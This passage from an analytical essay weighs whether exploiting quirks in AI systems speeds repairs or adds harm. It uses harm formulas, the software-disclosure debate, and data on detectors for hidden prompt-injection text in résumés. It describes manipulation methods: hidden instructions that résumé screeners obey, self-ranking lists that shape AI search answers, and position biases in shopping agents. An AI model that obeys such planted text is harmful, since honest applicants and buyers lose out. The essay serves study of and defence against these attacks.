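The subsidy makes it easier for B to reach a high score, so the decision-maker raises the cutoff to keep out unqualified members of A. It then makes fewer mistakes, wrongly rejecting 4.8% of group B instead of wrongly admitting 12.8% of group A. But everyone in that 4.8% would have got in without the subsidy. Others in B still get in but spend more. Under the cost function above, someone with a score of 0.35 spends 0.47 to reach the old cutoff and 0.99 to reach the new one, even with the subsidy. Members of A also face the higher cutoff and get no subsidy.

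The theorem shows that a subsidy can harm everyone it is meant to help, not that it usually does. The decision-maker could prevent the harm by paying the subsidy without changing the cutoff. It may be unwilling to do that, because it pays the subsidy to make its decisions more accurate. An employer that gave poorer applicants free help with their résumés could cause the same harm if it then raised the score needed for an interview.

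### False accusations

A filter can also harm people who never gamed anything, much as Google's updates took readers away from some honest publishers. The hireEZ study, in which Zhang and colleagues ran two detectors on 62,029 résumés, allows an estimate of how often this would happen to job applicants. The rule-based detector, which produced their main counts, flagged 793 résumés. The other, which compares pictures of the pages with the extracted text, also flagged 517 of those.

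The researchers checked 100 of those 517 by hand, and all contained real manipulation. They also checked 100 of the 276 that only the rule-based detector had flagged, and 60 were real. This implies 517 + 0.6 × 276, or about 683, real cases and about 110 false ones, which is 14% of everyone flagged. Because the estimate relies on samples, the number of false cases could easily be between 85 and 135. Typical causes of false flags were decorative text in the background color, pieces of watermark left by conversion software, and oddly formatted headers.

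At the same rates, a platform that handled 10 million résumés a year and automatically rejected every flagged one would reject about 128,000 applicants, some 18,000 of them wrongly. These figures are projections. The study affected no hiring decisions, although both detectors now run in hireEZ's production systems. An applicant rejected this way would probably get the same message as any other rejected applicant, and so have no reason to send a clean copy. The employer wouldn't discover the mistake because it would never interview the applicant.

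The platform could cheaply check the 128,000 flagged résumés a second time. The page-comparison detector costs about 1.3 cents per résumé, so running it on only those would cost about $1,700. If the platform rejected only the applicants whom both detectors flagged, it would avoid most of the 18,000 wrongful rejections. It would also let through about 27,000 applicants who had hidden text, unless a person reviewed the cases where the detectors disagreed.

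Employers that use a general-purpose detector could do far more damage. Zhang and colleagues tested three such detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed manipulation. The counts below follow from their reported accuracy rates.

| Detector | Real cases caught, out of 100 | Honest résumés flagged, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 5 | About 6 |
| PromptArmor | 7 | About 5 |
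| DataSentinel | 87 | More than 9,000 |

An employer would soon notice that DataSentinel was rejecting nearly everyone. PromptGuard would reject only about 11 people in 10,000, more than half of them innocent, so its mistakes would be much harder to notice.

Instead of rejecting applicants for hidden text, the employer can have its software delete the text before scoring the résumé. Cheats then lose only their unfair advantage, and honest applicants aren't penalized for a stray watermark. But the page-comparison detector sometimes reported visible text as hidden, and deleting that text could remove a real qualification.

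## When exploitation reduces total harm and when it adds to it

Despite these losses, exploitation can reduce the total harm if the quirk was already hurting people and the exploiters get it fixed much sooner.

Let *b* be the harm that a quirk does each month by itself, and *h* the extra harm each month when people exploit it. The repair takes T₀ months without exploiters and T₁ months with them, counting from when the exploitation starts. Exploitation lowers total harm only if

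(*b* + *h*) × T₁ < *b* × T₀

Suppose a shopping agent's preference for the first product on a page causes buyers 1 unit of harm a month, and sellers who exploit it add 4. Without those sellers, the developer would take 36 months to fix it, and the total harm would be 36. If exploitation leads to a fix after 6 months, the total is 5 × 6 = 30, so buyers are harmed less overall. If the fix takes 9 months, the total is 45, and they are harmed more. The break-even point is 7.2 months, a fifth of 36, because exploitation makes the monthly harm five times as large.

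The exploiters would also have to be almost certain to bring about the repair. If nobody noticed them for 36 months, the harm would be 180. If the chance of a repair after 6 months is *p*, and otherwise there is none until month 36, the expected harm is 30*p* + 180(1 − *p*). This is below 36 only if *p* is more than 96%. If the company had a 70% chance of noticing the exploitation and a 70% chance of acting on it once noticed, *p* would be 49% and the expected harm about 107.

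### Quirks that do no harm by themselves

If *b* is zero, the right side of the inequality is zero, so any harm from exploitation adds to the total. For example, a résumé screener that obeys hidden instructions hurts nobody until an applicant uses them. Fixing it sooner only protects people from exploiters, so the exploiters can't claim to have reduced the total harm.

Other quirks do harm even when nobody exploits them. A screener that favors chatbot-written summaries holds back people who write their own. AlpacaEval's bias toward long answers was probably misranking chatbots before developers began competing for high rankings, and its makers corrected the bias once competition showed how much it mattered. Exploiting quirks like these has the best chance of preventing more harm than it causes.

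The repair also has to remove the quirk. A filter that blocks only the exploiters' trick ends *h* but leaves *b* until month T₀, for a total of

(*b* + *h*) × T₁ + *b* × (T₀ − T₁) = *b* × T₀ + *h* × T₁

This is always more than *b* × T₀. In the shopping example, a filter installed after 6 months would bring the total to 60, compared with 36 if nobody had exploited the quirk. The total would be higher still if the filter also delayed the full repair.

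### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the resources the fix takes and the harm it causes, including harm to honest people whom it wrongly penalizes. In the example, a repair after 6 months saves 6 units, so it isn't worthwhile if that harm and those resources add up to 6 units more than they would with waiting. That could easily happen if a routine model update would have removed the quirk with no extra resources or harm.

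A repair can also fix other quirks. Suppose the 9-month repair removes a second quirk that does half a unit of harm a month and would otherwise have lasted until month 36. This prevents 13.5 units of harm and lowers the total from 45 to 31.5, so exploitation now reduces harm.

Minor exploitation may also alert a company to a weakness before someone uses it to do more harm. Suppose a quirk does no harm by itself (*b* = 0), and pranksters exploit it for three months, doing 1 unit of harm a month, before the company fixes it. Without them, there is a 50% chance that fraudsters would have found it and done 30 units of harm. The pranksters do 3 units of harm and prevent an expected 15. Exploiting such a quirk can therefore reduce total harm, but only by preventing worse exploitation later.

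Finally, testers might have found the quirk without doing the harm. If they had got the shopping agent fixed after 6 months, total harm would have been 6 units instead of 30, so testing would be the better choice unless it cost the equivalent of more than 24 units. There is a stronger case that exploiters are useful when nobody would have paid a tester to look.

### Rescorla's case against publishing flaws

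Security researchers had a similar debate about software two decades ago. In a 2004 paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla asked whether finding flaws and publishing them with a fix reduces attacks. Attackers learn about the flaw when it is published, and many users take months to install the fix, so attackers may break into computers that would otherwise have been safe.

Let C_pub be the harm from attacks after publication, and C_priv the harm that attackers do beforehand if they find the flaw first and use it secretly. If *p* is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw themselves, publishing it reduces harm only if

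*p* × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do 2 units of harm and public ones 10, *p* has to be more than 10/12, or 83%.

Security flaws usually do no harm until someone attacks, so this is the case where *b* is zero and the benefit comes from stopping worse attackers. Rescorla was also considering finders who do no harm themselves. If even their work might not be worthwhile, exploiting flaws is harder to justify.

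Rescorla thought that a secretly used flaw would most likely become public after someone used it to attack an observant operator, and he cited an estimate that this takes about a month on average. But none of the exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart later interviewed for RAND believed that a customer's use had revealed a flaw. Rescorla also found no good data showing that embarrassment makes companies write more secure software.

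### Whether the pool of flaws shrinks

*p* depends partly on how many flaws there are, since two searchers will rarely find the same one when there are many. If people are running out of flaws to find, they should find fewer as the program gets older.

Rescorla looked for such a decline in 1,391 flaws from a US government database. He estimated each flaw's age from the release date of the earliest version known to have it. He grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clearly significant decline in discoveries. Four operating systems he examined separately showed no significant trend. His most optimistic estimate was that people take about 2.5 years to find half the flaws.

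He concluded that the evidence didn't show enough improvement in security to justify the effort of finding and publishing flaws. However, his estimates were so uncertain that they could have missed a real decline in the supply of flaws. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, also objected that the database left out many flaws and could misdate the discovery of others by several months.

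*Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter's 2006 reply to Rescorla, used better records of a single operating system, OpenBSD. It traced 140 flaws through the source code to find when each had entered, and 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about two thirds of the flaws in that first version.

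The two papers disagree more about whether there is any decline than about its speed. Ozment and Schechter found that it took at least 2.6 years for half the older flaws to be discovered, which is close to Rescorla's most optimistic figure. They chose OpenBSD because its developers cared unusually strongly about security, so the result may not apply to other software.

They also could not adjust for how hard people were looking, so fewer reports might mean fewer flaws or fewer searchers. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people making security fixes to Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so counts like these may partly reflect how many people are at work.

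Later evidence supports Ozment and Schechter. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

### What carries over to AI models

The number of quirks in AI models may fall more slowly than the number of flaws in OpenBSD did, if it falls at all. At least 61% of the code in the last version of OpenBSD that Ozment and Schechter studied was unchanged from the first, so fixed flaws tended to stay fixed. But a new version of a language model can behave differently throughout. For example, an update to Gemini replaced a slight preference for the bottom row of products with a stronger preference for the top row.

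Exploiters can move to another quirk after a repair. If they always find one that is just as profitable, *h* continues until month T₀ and the total harm is *b* × T₁ + *h* × T₀. In the shopping example, that comes to 6 + 144 = 150, even though the developer repaired the first quirk after only 6 months. Exploitation reduces harm only if each repair leaves exploiters with fewer or more expensive tricks.

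A repair is more likely to reduce total harm if the developer learns something general from it. In a June 2004 mailing-list discussion with the same title as Rescorla's paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Ariel Waissbein told Rescorla that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and finds lasting solutions. Rescorla's paper makes a similar exception for research into new kinds of flaws. By this reasoning, the first person to show that models follow instructions in hidden text contributed much more than an applicant who hid text after many others had done so.

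Rescorla noted that a company might not need to publish a flaw if it could fix it without revealing it. Chatbot developers are better placed to do this than most software makers were in 2004, because they can replace the model for everyone at once without mentioning the quirk. But an employer whose screener still runs on an older version is in much the same position as someone who hasn't installed a software fix.

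Research on publishing software flaws also gives some support to the idea that pressure speeds repairs. Ozment describes a study by Arora and colleagues, who found that publishing a flaw immediately made companies fix it faster and made them more likely to fix it at all, but also led to more attacks. Cavusoglu and colleagues, also cited by Ozment, modeled flaws that affect several companies' products and found that no publication policy could guarantee that all the companies would release a fix. Similarly, when several AI models share a quirk, one developer may fix it quickly, but exploiters can keep using it on the other models.

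### How long the known weaknesses have lasted

An exposure window is the time between the first profitable use of a quirk and an effective fix. The dates available for AI weaknesses give only rough limits on its length.

| Weakness | Early evidence | Later event | What the dates show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers that repeat self-published rankings | BBC article in February 2026 | Google changed its policy wording 86 days later | The trick still worked after the change |
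| Hidden text in résumés | Files from 2019 contain it | Researchers reported specialized detection in 2026 | At least six years before that report |
| Position effects in shopping agents | Researchers reported them in 2025 | Researchers found them again in 2026 | No general repair, and no proof that sellers exploited them |

The 86 days don't measure how long a repair took. The new wording added no rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), and nothing shows that the BBC article prompted it. Germain's follow-up, *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), reports that an SEO specialist had just used the same trick to make Google tell people he was good at building sandcastles.

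Better signs of a partial repair came in the autumn. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that Google's AI Overviews had reduced their citations of lists in which a company ranks itself first. Of the AI answers that cited such lists, 83% didn't mention the company that wrote the list. This makes the trick less valuable but doesn't end it. Schwartz (2026), in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, reports that when an interviewer asked Google's John Mueller about such lists, he said the company's systems would eventually catch up. The exposure window therefore seems to have still been open in late October, more than eight months after the BBC article. It had opened before the article, since the trick was already widespread by then.

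The résumé figure isn't specific to language models, because its six years also cover older keyword software. The 2026 detectors protect only the employers who use them.

### How to estimate the time without exploiters

We can't learn T₀ from these cases, because nobody can observe when a company would have repaired the same quirk if exploiters had left it alone. Ordinary software offers a hint. Rescorla cites a study in which bugs in the Linux kernel lasted 1.8 years on average, while the curve he fitted to data on security flaws implies about four years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but he points out that ordinary bugs often cause obvious failures and security flaws often don't. T₀ is probably longest for quirks whose harm nobody notices, so exploitation could speed up their repair the most.

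To estimate T₀ for AI models, researchers could follow a large group of quirks that nobody is exploiting. For each quirk, they would need the first model version that had it, the date the developer learned of it, and the first version without it. They could find the versions by running the same tests on old and new models, if developers kept the old ones available. Leaving out quirks that remain at the end of the study would make T₀ look too short, so researchers should count each of these as having lasted at least until then.

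Researchers could compare unexploited quirks with exploited ones that do similar harm and are equally hard to find. Without that matching, the comparison would probably give exploiters too much credit, because they tend to use quirks that are easy to find, which testers might also have found early.

Developers' internal records would help to separate exploitation's effect on discovery from its effect on repair. If a quirk was already on a developer's repair list when exploitation began, exploitation didn't alert the developer to it, and the planned repair date would give a rough estimate of T₀. In the hot-dog case, the AI companies' records might show whether Germain's article or anyone's exploitation sped up the repair.

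An experiment could measure part of the effect more directly. Testers could privately report 200 minor quirks to a developer and include, for a randomly chosen half, a demonstration of how someone could profit from the quirk. Any difference in repair time between the halves would show how much the threat of exploitation speeds up repairs of known quirks, but not how much sooner exploiters expose unknown ones.
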